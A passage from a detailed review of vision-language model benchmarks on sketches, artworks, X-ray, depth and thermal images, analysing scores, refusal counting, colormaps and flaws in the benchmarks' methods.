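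The team then tested two of the nine models without the sketch. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.84 with the real sketch, 0.84 with a blank canvas and 0.86 with no image. It apparently relied on a language prior, such as that people draw the body of a cup before its handle, rather than on the drawing. LLaVA-1.5-7B didn't benefit from the sketch either, but its order was no better than a random shuffle even with the sketch. The team didn't run this check on the other seven models, which may have made some use of the picture.

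In a second experiment, which depended on the image, the researchers asked where a named part was and examined the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each patch of the image influences the answer. They counted a success if attention was strongest on the right part. Accuracy fell as they removed the colour from photographs and then replaced them with increasingly abstract sketches. The experiment usefully complements the DALL-E 3 control because removing colour leaves everything in the picture where it was.

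On hand-drawn sketches, LLaVA-1.5-13B did best of the five open models in this experiment. Its attention peaked on the right part of an object 46% of the time, and on the right object in a scene 61% of the time. CLIPSeg, a program built to outline whatever a phrase describes, reached 56% and 67%. Attention is only an indirect sign of what a model will answer, and the five models are all old. When Utintu and colleagues asked about parts that weren't there, the model never said they were missing, and it placed "the bell of the airplane" at the top of the wing.

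*O3SLM* (2025), which presents a model built to handle sketches, states that existing models fail on them. This claim is too broad for simple tasks, such as naming a drawn dog, but more plausible for harder ones, such as finding a sketched object in a photograph.

### Recognising an artwork and interpreting it

Delacroix's painting of Medea shows her about to kill her children. In *Artwork Interpretation with Vision Language Models*, Padó and Thomas (2025) showed the painting, without its title, to a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. The model correctly described a nude woman on rocky ground with children in her arms and beside her, but wrongly called the scene "a tender and intimate moment" that evoked maternal love and serenity.

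Padó and Thomas asked three open models eight questions about each of 38 artworks and judged the answers by hand. The models described the contents surprisingly well and often identified the emotion, but they were unreliable on symbols and failed on highly abstract works. They could also contradict themselves. A smaller Qwen model wrote that a strong wind was bending the trees in a landscape by Corot, then described a gentle breeze and a tranquil mood in its next answer. The study is small and its models are modest, so it is more useful for examples than for measuring how often such errors happen.

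*VQArt-Bench* (Alfarano, Venturoli and Negueruela del Castillo, 2025) is a much larger test. Language models wrote its 14,463 four-option questions from Wikipedia articles about artworks. Human reviewers checked a quarter of the questions and found no invented content in more than 98% of those. Gemini 2.5 led the 14 models with 71% overall, although its scores on the separate skills imply about 73%. The open model Kimi-VL scored 67% and GPT-4o scored 64%.

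Most of these questions are about what is visible, such as how many companions stand beside Diana or where God the Father appears. Gemini 2.5 answered 66% of the counting questions correctly, compared with 80% of the questions that require reasoning about the scene. Counting in paintings was therefore still difficult two years after the elephant example in BenchLMM.

Alfarano and colleagues suggest that reasoning questions need less knowledge of individual details, and that the wrong options in the counting questions are more tempting. The wording of the reasoning questions may also help models. One question asks for the likely profession of the people in a picture, given their clothes, and offers royalty and three kinds of performer as answers. A model could narrow down the answer without seeing the picture. Running the test without images would show how much the wording helps.

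Alfarano and colleagues also argue that art is harder than ordinary images, because InstructBLIP scored 59% on SEED-Bench, a general image test with similar categories, and 24% on their own test. That comparison is unreliable because InstructBLIP scored only 10% on counting, where random guessing would score about 25%. A model that just couldn't make out the paintings should score close to chance, so something else was going wrong, perhaps in how it chose between the options.

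*CARTBENCH* (2026) tests interpretation in more depth, using Chinese works from the Palace Museum in Beijing. The models it tests include Qwen3-VL-235B, GPT-5-mini and GLM-4.6V, which are all from 2025 and among the newest in any of these tests. Newer and larger models may well do better.

The main part of the benchmark has 14,421 questions on 1,589 artworks. GPT-5.2 wrote them from the museum's catalogue, and an art expert who checked 1,000 found one error. Qwen3-VL-235B answered 84% correctly and GPT-5-mini 79%. On questions that ask for the period of a work from its style, their scores fell to 56% and 46%, while Qwen3-VL-235B scored between 81% and 94% on every other type. Dating a work requires knowledge as well as visual perception, so the lower scores don't show that the models perceived the works poorly.

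Gemini 2.5 Flash got only 48% overall, behind a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. This is surprising because Gemini 2.5 led on VQArt-Bench. Formatting may explain the low score, since the main test accepts only exact matches and would mark a correct answer in the wrong form as incorrect. In a separate writing task, Gemini 2.5 Flash included all the required headings in just 26% of its texts, while every other model did so in at least 97%.

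The writing task was to write an expert appreciation of each of 86 artworks. On a combined measure of similarity to reference texts, human writers averaged 0.698 and the best model 0.261. The true gap may be smaller, because the human writers may have relied on catalogue material similar to that behind the references. On a measure of four-character sequences shared with the references, the human texts scored 0.546 and the best model 0.146. Essays written independently about the same painting rarely overlap as much as the human texts and the references did. Experts also rated some of the texts directly, but only those of three models, so their ratings don't show the gap between models and people.

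Models did better when experts judged whether a new interpretation was defensible. Three experts read interpretations of 25 well-known works and accepted 88% of Qwen3-VL-235B's, 87% of GPT-5-mini's and 71% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. They most often rejected interpretations for giving the wrong dynasty or misreading what the picture showed. The accepted interpretations averaged between 3.6 and 3.7 out of 5, where 3 meant competent and 4 meant clearly distinctive.

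The hardest task in *CARTBENCH* was telling an original from a close imitation. Three models got six of the ten pairs right, and none did better. With only ten pairs, a model that was right 75% of the time in the long run would still get six or fewer about 22% of the time. But all ten models scored between four and six, about what random guessing would give. Experts who looked at the errors found that models gave too much weight to seals, inscriptions and fine detail, and too little to whether the brushwork was consistent across the whole picture.

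## How do scores compare across infrared, X-ray, depth and medical images?

All nine open models that Cai and colleagues tested on BenchLMM in 2023 scored lower on sensor images than on stylised ones. LLaVA-1.5-13B, for example, scored 74.6 on photographs, 59.3 on stylised images and 47.3 on sensor images. The sensor questions also tend to require more specialised knowledge, so it is unclear how much of this drop comes from the sensors.

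### What the sensors measure

An X-ray machine sends a beam through an object and records how much of it comes out on the other side. Wen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *OneFocus*, give the standard formula for the brightness of a point in such an image:

P = I₀ e^(−μx),

where I₀ is the strength of the beam before it enters, x is the thickness of the material and μ is how strongly that material absorbs X-rays. When two objects overlap, their values of μx add up, so the fractions of the beam that they let through multiply. Suppose a laptop lets through 30% of the beam and a knife behind it lets through 20%. Where they overlap, only 6% gets through. In a photograph the laptop would simply hide the knife. The X-ray image contains both, in a shade that belongs to neither, and photographs give a model little practice at separating objects in this way.

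Baggage scanners usually compare absorption at two X-ray energies and colour the image by type of material, often orange for organic matter and blue for metal. These colours are unrelated to the objects' real colours. Medical X-rays are usually grey, with the brightness scale reversed, so bone looks white because it absorbs a lot of the X-rays.

A CT scanner measures X-rays passing through the body from many angles, and a computer works out how strongly each point in a slice absorbs them. An MRI scanner uses a strong magnetic field and radio pulses instead of X-rays, and records the signals that come back from hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water and fat. The same fluid can look dark or bright on MRI depending on the settings.

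A depth sensor measures the distance to each point in a scene. Distances have no natural colour, so software assigns colours to them using a rule called a colormap. Near objects appear red in some colormaps and blue in others.

### The scores from 2023 and 2024

MultiTrust reused many of BenchLMM's sensor images with a better judge, so the two sets of scores cover similar material:

| Model and benchmark | Infrared | Baggage X-ray | Medical X-ray | MRI | CT |
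|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, BenchLMM | 55.0 | 50.0 | refused | refused | refused |
| GPT-4V, MultiTrust | 54.8 | refused | refused | 49.2 | 61.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, BenchLMM | 52.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 33.7 | 43.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, MultiTrust | 56.3 | 55.5 | 64.1 | 43.5 | 48.9 |
| Average of models that answered, MultiTrust | 52.3 | 40.4 | 58.1 | 39.8 | 44.9 |

Zhang and colleagues report an overall average of 47.2 for their 21 models, which includes aerial images (58.0) and driving scenes (35.9). The driving scenes have the lowest average of the seven categories even though they are ordinary colour photographs taken from a car, so a very low score in this benchmark does not have to come from an unusual sensor. Many of the driving questions ask what the car should do next, which takes more than recognising what is in the picture.

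The averages also hide large differences between models. On baggage X-rays, LLaVA-NeXT scored 58.5 and LLaVA-RLHF, from the same family, scored 15.9. InstructBLIP scored 65.2 on medical X-rays and 11.0 on baggage. Of BenchLMM's 200 baggage images, 40 contain nothing prohibited, so a model that always answered "none" would score roughly 20 on questions about what is in the bag. Four of MultiTrust's models scored lower. Their scores probably reflect how they respond to the question as well as how they process X-rays.

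### Counting refusals

GPT-4V refused different kinds of images in the two tests. In BenchLMM, it answered questions about baggage X-rays but declined to diagnose anything from medical X-rays, MRI or CT scans. In MultiTrust, it answered the MRI and CT questions but often refused those about baggage and medical X-rays. Claude 3 refused only the baggage images. GPT-4V's refusals may have differed because OpenAI changed its behaviour between the tests, or because the prompts were slightly different.

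Zhang and colleagues leave refused categories out of a model's average. GPT-4V's published 57.7, the highest score in the test, covers five categories, while LLaVA-NeXT's 54.5 covers all seven. LLaVA-NeXT did unusually well on the two X-ray categories that GPT-4V skipped (58.5 and 67.0), which raised its average. The comparison changes a lot with the way of counting:

| Way of counting | GPT-4V | LLaVA-NeXT |
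|---|---|---|
| As published | 57.7 | 54.5 |
| Only the five categories both answered | 57.7 | 51.2 |
| Only infrared, MRI and CT | 55.0 | 49.3 |
| All seven, with refusals as zero | 41.2 | 54.5 |

On the same five categories, GPT-4V's lead is 6.5 points, about twice the published 3.2. Scoring refusals as zero would put it 17th out of 21. That seems too harsh, since refusing to check a suitcase is safer than wrongly declaring it free of weapons. But leaving refusals out is too generous if a model refuses the questions it would have got wrong. To match LLaVA-NeXT over all seven categories, GPT-4V would have needed to average 46.6 on the two X-ray categories. It probably could have, since it scored 50.0 on baggage in BenchLMM under a stricter judge.

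GPT-4V's lead over Google's Gemini-Pro comes mostly from the driving scenes, where GPT-4V scored 54.0 and Gemini-Pro scored 32.5. On infrared, MRI and CT images together, GPT-4V scored 55.0 and Gemini-Pro scored 54.4.

*AutoTrust* (2024), a benchmark for driving, reports how often a model abstains separately from its accuracy, so frequent abstention is easy to spot. General models such as GPT-4o-mini abstained more often than models built for driving. Abstaining reduces the risk of a wrong answer, but a car in traffic may need a decision immediately.

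### Missing knowledge or trouble with the sensor?

Low medical scores may reflect missing medical knowledge more than trouble with the sensor. Cai and colleagues respond that models also misread baggage X-rays, where recognising the knives, guns and hammers takes only common knowledge. GPT-4V scored 50.0 on these X-rays, 31.5 points lower than on photographs, and LLaVA-1.5-13B's score dropped by 23.1 points.

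The reply does show that a lack of medical knowledge can't be the whole explanation, but not that the sensor accounts for the rest. Luggage is cluttered, and its contents overlap. *Can a Second-View Image Be a Language?* (2025) points out that human screeners routinely use a top view and a side view to work out which shape belongs to which object, whereas BenchLMM gives the model a single picture. The task also requires more than one kind of knowledge. Someone can know what a hammer is without knowing what it looks like end-on in an X-ray image, which people learn by looking at X-ray images.

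A fairer test would use the same questions for a photograph and an X-ray image of the same objects. Compass-XP, described by Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) in *STING-BEE*, has suitable images. It pairs 1,901 X-ray scans, 258 of which contain a threat, with photographs. They used it to test how well models classify scans, but not to compare performance on scans and photographs.

Velayudhan and colleagues' own dataset is much larger. They packed bags with everyday items and 20 kinds of threat, including explosives and 3D-printed guns, hid the threats to varying degrees, and ran the bags through an airport scanner. In two examples they show, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro missed a blade and a 3D-printed gun, while LLaVA-NeXT described the suitcases as medical scans. LLaVA-NeXT may have made this mistake because it was trained on many captioned medical X-rays and few of luggage. Velayudhan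 and colleagues note that medical images often come with text from web pages or radiologists, while descriptions of security scans are hard to get.

On about 39,000 questions with four options, LLaVA-1.5 scored 41.9%. On the questions designed to mislead, it scored 13.8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so something in the wrong options must have led it to choose them. Models made a similar mistake in BenchLMM, where they named weapons in a harmless bag after a question that assumed it contained some.

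The team's own model, trained on these scans, reached 52.8%. Five of its seven gains over LLaVA-1.5 end in .00, which is very unlikely by chance, so the size of the improvement needs checking.

### Newer models on baggage X-rays

Wen and colleagues tested newer open models in June 2026 on 40,589 multiple-choice questions about 7,904 baggage scans. Their own model, OneFocus, is Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained further on X-ray images. The average in the last column also includes two question types not shown in the table.

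| Model | Where is it? | How many? | What is it? | Misleading questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 27.0 | 46.7 | 37.0 | 68.9 | 44.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 70.7 | 43.9 | 28.5 | 50.2 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.2 | 45.2 | 33.1 | 54.8 | 56.9 |
| OneFocus-7B | 76.5 | 60.7 | 75.2 | 69.7 | 72.8 |

The two newer general models beat LLaVA-1.5 by about 13 points on average, but they were no better at counting objects and worse at naming them. Nearly all of their advantage came from questions about where an object is or what features it has, such as whether a power bank appears as a green rectangle. The sample questions have two or five options each. If those are typical, guessing would score about 30% overall.

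These results partly support Cai's reply, because models from 2025 still often fail to name things in luggage. But the task involves more than naming everyday objects. The 28 categories include seven kinds of knife and two kinds of cleaver, and they separate liquids in plastic bottles from those in glass or metal ones. A person with no training in screening would probably make some of the same mistakes.

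OneFocus gives better evidence about the cause. Its score for naming objects rose from 33.1 to 75.2 after training that changed only the language model and left the vision encoder from Qwen2.5-VL as it was. The encoder must therefore already have been passing on enough information to tell most of these objects apart, and the language model had to learn to interpret it. Part of the gain may come from learning the question format, but a 42-point rise is hard to explain that way alone.

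Wen and colleagues also compared the effects of training different parts of a smaller model. They scored its captions from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with reference captions. The untrained model scored 29.4. Adding a small set of trainable weights to the language model raised this to 55.8, and adding them to the vision encoder raised it to 54.9. They conclude that the difficulty lies in connecting visual features to words, and that the encoder already captures enough. The first claim is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, since training the encoder worked almost as well. Training either part could also have raised the score just by teaching the model the style of the captions.

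Scanners also differ. OneFocus, when trained only on its team's own images, scored 48.0% on the scans from *STING-BEE*, compared with 32.5% for Qwen2.5-VL without X-ray training. Much of what it learned carried over to another dataset, but it scored below the model trained on those scans, which reached 52.8%. Neither study includes a proprietary model from 2026, so their results don't show how well the strongest current models read luggage scans.

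### Seeing an object and understanding the measurement

A research group at KAIST in South Korea has built two benchmarks that score these abilities separately. *SPARK* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2024) contains about 4,000 images: 1,200 photographs, 1,200 thermal images, 1,200 depth images and 400 X-rays of body parts. The group used GPT-4 to write questions, and human annotators chose the right answers. Some of the 6,248 questions test perception: whether an object is present, how many there are, where it is, and what the scene shows. The others test reasoning about the situation or about the sensor, such as what it measured or why someone would use it.

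Averaged over the ten models in the test, the scores were:

| Skill | Photographs | Thermal | Depth | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 84.4 | 81.7 | 76.2 | 75.5 |
| Reasoning | 97.6 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 83.3 |

Reasoning scores fell by 14 to 16 points between photographs and sensor images, while perception scores fell by 3 to 9. Yu and colleagues conclude that models are deficient in reasoning about sensors. But reasoning scores were nearly perfect on photographs, and they were still at least as high as perception scores on every sensor. The two kinds of score aren't directly comparable, because the perception questions ask for a yes or no and the reasoning questions offer several options. Reasoning about the sensor may also be easier when the image is a photograph, because nothing about the measurement is unusual.

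The researchers then put a short statement before each sensor question, such as "This is a thermal image." InternVL2-8B's score rose from 61.5 to 85.5 on thermal images and from 79.9 to 99.6 on depth images. GPT-4o's score rose from 92.0 to 94.0 on thermal images and from 85.8 to 99.6 on depth images. On X-rays, the statement added at most 3.3 points for any of the five models they tested. They infer that the models already contain information about these sensors but fail to use it.

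That may be right, but a score of 99.6 suggests that many of the depth questions are easy once the type of sensor is known. The sensor's name is almost enough to answer a question about what the sensor is for.

*Enhanced Vision-Language Models for Diverse Sensor Understanding* (Chung, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents the group's later benchmark, VS-TDX, which has harder questions. It uses 6,791 images from 13 public datasets, made up of 1,867 thermal, 2,781 depth and 2,143 X-ray images. The X-rays include both bodies and luggage. GPT-4o drafted the 10,160 questions and six annotators reviewed them. The wrong options are deliberately tempting, and many would be reasonable if the image were a photograph, such as one that explains a bright area as reflected light. VS-TDX has no photographs for comparison, so it can't measure how much a model's scores drop on sensor images.

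The test covers 12 models. The newest is InternVL-3.5-8B, from 2025:

| Skill | Thermal | Depth | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, average of 12 models | 67.2 | 65.3 | 66.9 |
| Sensor understanding, average of 12 models | 60.1 | 32.6 | 70.9 |
| Perception, InternVL-3.5-8B | 76.7 | 72.0 | 74.8 |
| Sensor understanding, InternVL-3.5-8B | 66.0 | 43.1 | 81.6 |

Models had the most trouble with depth images. They perceived objects in them about as well as in the other types, but were right only a third of the time about what the measurements meant. On X-rays, nine of the 12 models did better on sensor understanding than on perception. So models are not always better at seeing what is in a sensor image than at reasoning about the sensor.

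The paper's summary scores partly hide this, because they average the sensor questions with easier questions about the situation in the picture. GPT-4o's summary score for understanding depth images is 59.3, but it scored 33.6 on the sensor questions alone.

The colormap is a likely reason for the difference. Textbooks explain why bone looks white in an X-ray image, so a language model can recall that without looking closely. Whether red means near or far depends on the particular depth image, so a model can't recall it from a textbook. A model that assumes the wrong colormap would consistently get such questions wrong, which could explain why Qwen2-VL-7B scored only 19.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Chung and colleagues show an example in which a model they had trained on sensor images still made this error, taking red to mean near in a picture where it meant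 far.

Explaining to a model how a sensor works isn't enough to prevent that mistake. Such a description raised the score of Phantom-7B, a small open model, for understanding depth images only from 29.6 to 42.4. Training on 600 sensor images raised it to 65.3, which suggests the low score was largely because the model hadn't learned to interpret the images.

People can often work out the colormap from the scene, since the floor at the bottom of the frame is usually closest to the camera. Twenty people without specialist screening for the task averaged 95.1% on 45 sampled questions about all three sensors, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4o. The 21.8-point gap is approximate, because GPT-4o's score closely matches its average over the whole benchmark and so probably doesn't come from the same 45 questions.

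## What do models get wrong in thermal images?

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off, so it works in complete darkness. Two large benchmarks, ThermEval and IF-Bench, test vision-language models on thermal images. The best models answer more than four in five IF-Bench questions correctly, but ThermEval concludes that models "consistently fail" at reasoning about temperature. Much of the difference comes from what the questions ask.

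### From temperatures to colours

Junca and Junca (2026), in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, used a camera that measures a temperature at each of 160 × 120 pixels. The model they tested takes video rather than temperatures, so they had to convert one into the other. They began by choosing the ends of the scale, low and high, so that only the coldest 2% and the hottest 2% of readings in a clip fell outside it. Each temperature t then gets a position on the scale,

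u = (t − low) / (high − low),

and a colormap turns that position into a colour. Theirs runs from black through purple and orange to pale yellow.

Suppose a room's temperatures run from 20 to 36 degrees Celsius and someone's forehead is at 34. On a colour scale covering that range, the forehead is at 14/16, or 0.88, which is nearly the brightest colour. If a large radiator at 68 degrees comes into view, the scale stretches to include it, and the forehead drops to 14/48, or 0.29, and turns dark purple, even though its temperature hasn't changed. Switching to another colormap would change the colours again.

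Reading temperatures from a thermal image requires the colormap and the values at both ends of the scale, which is why many thermal images include a numbered colour bar. Without one, the image shows only which things are warmer than others, and sometimes not even that. *Safe-Night VLA* (2026), a study of robots with thermal cameras, points out that an object at the same temperature as its background can vanish from the image, and no model can recover contrast that the camera didn't record.

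### Recognising a thermal image and reading its scale

Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *ThermEval*, tested 25 models on about 55,000 questions. They had trained one of the models on thermal images, while the other 24 had no thermal training from the team and no examples in the prompt. The seven tasks, roughly from easiest to hardest, were telling thermal images from ordinary ones, doing so under different colormaps, counting people, reading the colour bar, comparing temperatures, estimating a temperature, and estimating it at different distances. For the temperature questions, the team photographed 35 adults indoors and outdoors with a camera that stores a temperature for every pixel.

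Most recent models can tell a thermal image from an ordinary one almost perfectly. The colormap task is a weaker test because every image in it is thermal, so a model that always answers "thermal" scores 100%. This is why BLIP-2, a model from 2023, scored above 90% on it despite scoring about 50% at telling thermal images from ordinary ones.

Models made the most errors when thermal images were plain grey. Averaged over 16 open models and two sets of street scenes, accuracy was 81% in grey, 86% in *summer*, 88% in *spring*, 92% in *viridis* and 96% in *magma*. Unlike a purple and orange street, a grey thermal image looks a lot like a black-and-white photograph. The results for the other colours agree with Shrivastava and colleagues, who report that unusual colormaps such as *spring* and *summer* cause more errors than common ones such as *magma*. Old or very small models made most of the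 errors, and InternVL3-38B, a larger open model, made almost none in any colour.

In the counting task, models tended to undercount people. InternVL3-38B was off by an average of 2.93 people in driving scenes, compared with 1.73 for human annotators. Its average signed error was −2.91, so it hardly ever counted too many. InternVL3-8B tended to answer 11 when it couldn't determine the count.

Most of the newer models read the numbers on the colour bar without error. The exceptions failed in odd ways:

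- InternVL3-8B often lost the decimal point and turned 33.5 into 335.
- MiniCPM-V 2.6 sometimes added 200 to the true value.
- LLaVA-1.5 got the ends of the scale right only 1% of the time.

Mistakes like these can dominate an average. If a model reads nine temperatures perfectly and reports the tenth as 335 instead of 33.5, its mean absolute error (the average size of the gap between its estimates and the true values) is about 30 degrees. InternVL3-8B's error was 31.9 degrees when the question gave a pixel's coordinates, but that figure may reflect a minority of absurd answers more than the model's typical one. It would have been useful to report the median error as well.

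### Does the colormap change the answer?

To test whether colour matters, a researcher can ask a model about the content of one image in several colours and see if the answer changes. This is a stronger test than asking it to name the type of image. Vohra, Jiang and Xu (2026) did this with medical images in *Mutual Colormap Dependence*. They used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-VL-235B, and told every model to ignore the colormap.

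Models often give different answers when asked the same thing twice, so some changes would happen without any recolouring. Vohra and colleagues separate the two effects using entropy, H, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer and grows as its answers become more mixed. With K colormaps, their measure is

H(all answers pooled) − (1/K) Σ H(answers under colormap k).

If a model always answers "yes" under three colormaps and "no" under three others, the pooled entropy is log 2, or 0.69, and the entropy within each colormap is zero, so the measure is 0.69. If the model answers "yes" or "no" at random with equal probability, both entropies are 0.69 and the measure is zero, because colour doesn't affect its answers.

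The colormap affected all four models' answers about 64 chest X-rays. For 29 of the X-rays, at least one of the five colour versions changed Claude's answer from the one it usually gave in grey. Repeating the question in grey would have changed its answer for about four. Qwen's accuracy fell from 54% in grey to between 32% and 41% in colour, mostly because it declined to answer more often.

These questions were very hard for the models. Half of the X-rays showed the finding in question, so a model that always answered "no" would score 50%, and Claude scored 56% in grey. On an easier set of 50 medical questions, Claude scored 80% in grey and between 74% and 82% in colour. I suspect colour affects answers mainly when a model has little other evidence to use. Nobody seems to have run the same test on thermal images, where some questions are about the measured values themselves.

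### Do models "consistently fail" on temperature?

The temperature tasks are the core of ThermEval. The table shows the human baseline, Gemini 3 Pro's score, and the best score by any open model without thermal training. Errors are in degrees Celsius.

| Task | People | Gemini 3 Pro | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two people has the hotter forehead, nose or chest? | 84% | 74% | 61% |
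| Rank one person's forehead, nose and chest by temperature | 54% | 61% | 53% |
| Temperature at a marked point, error | 2.73 | 1.86 | 2.88 |
| Temperature of a body part, error | 2.04 | 1.47 | 1.51 |
| The same from 10 feet away, error | 1.22 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

Gemini 3 Pro beat people on every row of the results but one, and nine open models had smaller errors than people when estimating temperatures from 10 feet away. So it is wrong to say that Gemini 3 Pro or the open models "consistently fail" when compared with people.

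The claim fits the comparison of two people much better. There were only 155 of these questions, so a model that guesses would usually score between 42% and 58%, and most models did no better than that. Five models scored exactly 39%, and the best open model scored 61%, the score those five would get if all their answers were reversed. These scores would result if the hotter person stood on the same side in 61% of the questions, the best open model always named that side, and the other five always named the opposite side. The individual answers would show whether this happened.

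People did better than Gemini 3 Pro at comparing two people's temperatures but worse at estimating a temperature. Comparing only requires seeing which patch is further along the colour scale. Estimating requires matching a colour to a position on the scale and converting that position to a number, which people do by eye and not very well. A short program that looked up the pixel's colour on the scale would be almost exact, so the human baseline is a low standard for estimation.

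### How a constant guess would score

It is an even lower bar than it appears, because skin temperatures vary so little. Shrivastava and colleagues don't report the score of a model that gives the same sensible temperature every time, but their results allow an estimate. If a model's answers are unrelated to the true temperatures, then

variance of its errors = variance of its answers + variance of the true temperatures.

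BLIP-2's answers about marked points were too low by 31.3 degrees on average, with a standard deviation of only 3.35, as though it had answered close to zero every time. The true temperatures at those points must then average about 31 or 32 degrees and vary no more than the model's errors do, so their standard deviation is at most 3.35. For bell-shaped data, the average distance from the mean is about 0.8 standard deviations. Always answering "31.5" would therefore be off by about 2.7 degrees on average, the same as people.

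The same reasoning gives about 2.1 degrees for body parts, based on LLaVA-1.5's results. That model could hardly ever read the scale. For the tests at fixed distances it gives 1.0 to 1.1 degrees, based on the results of ChartGemma, a small model built for charts. People's errors were 2.0 degrees for body parts and 1.2 at fixed distances. These estimates assume that the three weak models were not using the temperatures, which seems likely. ChartGemma was off by 13.7 degrees when given a pixel's coordinates, yet it beat people at all three distances.

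So matching people on these tasks is no evidence that a model can read a thermal image. At marked points, Gemini 3 Pro's error of 1.86 is well below the constant guess's 2.7, which suggests that the model uses the scale. No open model without thermal training beat the constant guess on that task. On body parts, InternVL3-38B's error of 1.51 is better than a constant guess, but most open models do about as well as the guess or worse.

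A constant answer works only if it is close to the true temperatures, though. InternVL3-8B and MiniCPM-V 2.6 sometimes ignored the image and answered 37 degrees, the normal temperature inside the body. This is a language prior, as in the luggage questions. A thermal camera measures the skin's surface, which is cooler. In the distance tests, LLaVA-1.5's estimates were too high by 3.9 to 5.5 degrees, about the same error as always answering 37.

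Shrivastava and colleagues also tested for priors directly by warming or cooling the forehead, nose or chest in an image by up to 3 degrees, leaving the rest unchanged, and asking a small Qwen2.5-VL model for the temperature. If the model were reading the image, its answers would change with the temperature and its error would stay roughly the same. Instead, the error rose from 3.6 degrees after one degree of cooling to 5.2 after three, and fell from 2.4 degrees after one degree of warming to 1.9 after three. The model kept giving the same few values, which were too high, so warming the skin brought the true temperature closer to them.

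They then repeated the test on a version of the model they had trained on thermal images. Its error was 1.0 degree on untouched images, 2.3 after 3 degrees of warming and 3.0 after 3 degrees of cooling. They describe this growth in both directions as a more consistent response to temperature. I read it the other way, because the error grows to about the size of the change when the model's answer hardly moves. The trained model had apparently learned better typical temperatures, so its low error on untouched images may not mean that it can read temperature from them.

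### What models can see in infrared scenes

Zhang and colleagues released IF-Bench in December 2025. Few of its multiple-choice questions depend on exact temperatures. Of the 47 model versions tested, 42 scored above 90% on recognising the scene, such as an urban highway. Models did much worse on counting, where the best score was 70.7%, and on spatial relations, such as which of two cars is in front, where the best was 68.5%. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Vision-1.6 had the highest average, at 84.2%.

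Larger models generally did better. The table shows three sizes of InternVL3.5 and the correlation between model size and score, which the team calculated within each model family and then averaged across families.

| Skill | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 241 billion | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the scene | 92.9 | 92.6 | 95.5 | 0.42 |
| Counting objects | 35.2 | 45.0 | 70.7 | 0.86 |
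| Spatial relations | 37.5 | 52.3 | 66.7 | 0.70 |
| Finding hot and cold areas | 40.0 | 61.8 | 73.8 | 0.77 |
| Explaining heat patterns | 36.9 | 82.8 | 95.8 | 0.63 |
| Average of all ten skills | 56.6 | 69.1 | 83.9 | 0.76 |

Size helped least with scenes, where even the smallest model had little room to improve. Larger models also didn't always score higher. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 78.8, slightly more than Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an older model nine times its size.

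The effect of model size is less clear in ThermEval. InternVL3-38B had the lowest error in its family on body parts, but it was no better than the 8-billion-parameter version at comparing two people, and worse at ranking body parts. If most models are guessing on a task, there is no reason to expect larger ones to do better.

Models probably score high on explaining heat patterns partly because of how the questions are worded. In one question, the model must choose why several people have uniform heat signatures. The options are that they are all doing different things, that they are in a cold place, that the air is very hot, or that their clothes are made of the same material. A model can rule out some of these without seeing the image. In another, it must choose whether a crowd, some trees, the ground or the sky shows the most thermal activity, and the crowd is a likely answer for any image.

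Zhang and colleagues ran a relevant experiment for a different purpose. They used an image editor to turn the infrared images into ordinary-looking colour pictures, which removed most of the information about heat, and gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B only those pictures. Its score for explaining heat patterns fell from 88.6 to 77.8, still more than three times what guessing would give, and its score for finding hot and cold areas fell from 58.9 to 50.0. Running the questions with no image would be a cleaner check.

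*Right Answer, Wrong Heat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated IF-Bench with newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, both at 86.2%. Each model also had to explain its answers, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each explanation cited proper evidence. Averaged over 11 models, 36.9% of the explanations for correct answers did not.

That figure overstates the problem for strong models. It was 4% for GPT-5.5 and 18% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but above 60% for three models with only one or two billion parameters. It was highest, at 49%, for recognising the scene, where a model can reasonably identify a road from its shape. For the two skills that are about heat, it was 13% and 16%. A model's explanation may also differ from how it reached its answer, so a poor explanation doesn't prove that the model was right by luck.

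### What each format can detect

InternVL3-38B's scores on IF-Bench and ThermEval show how much the format matters. The model scored 94.3% on explaining heat patterns in IF-Bench, but 48% on ThermEval's comparison of two people, where guessing gives 50%. A model can know that engines are hot and that crowds stand out against the ground but still be unable to tell which of two similar shades is warmer.

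Multiple-choice questions can't reveal some of the worst errors in ThermEval. A model that would otherwise answer 335 degrees will pick something more reasonable because 335 isn't among the options. Counting questions in IF-Bench sometimes offer ranges, such as "between 20 and 30", so they don't show whether a model was out by one person or by nine, or whether it usually counts too few.

Numerical answers show the size and direction of an error, but the average error can mislead. A few misplaced decimal points can greatly inflate it, and a model can keep it low by giving the same well-chosen number every time. Multiple-choice questions have a known score for guessing, at least when the wrong options are plausible, and they can test things that have no numerical answer, such as what a person in the picture is doing.

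Neither benchmark uses the same content questions for thermal images and matching photographs, so neither measures how much the sensor itself lowers the scores. *Thermo-VL* (Thushara, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Its model, which has an extra encoder for thermal images, scored 88.7% on yes-or-no questions about ordinary images and 82.2% on questions about thermal ones, but the two sets of questions differ.

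### Human activity in thermal video

The best evidence on the sensor's effect comes from *Failure Modes of Vision-Language Models for Human Activity Understanding in Thermal HRI* (Hu and Chen, 2026), where HRI means human-robot interaction. In October 2026, Hu and Chen tested seven open models on 118 thermal recordings of people indoors, each paired with an ordinary video of the same events. The models had to list every interaction between a person and an object, such as sitting on a stool, and give its start and end times.

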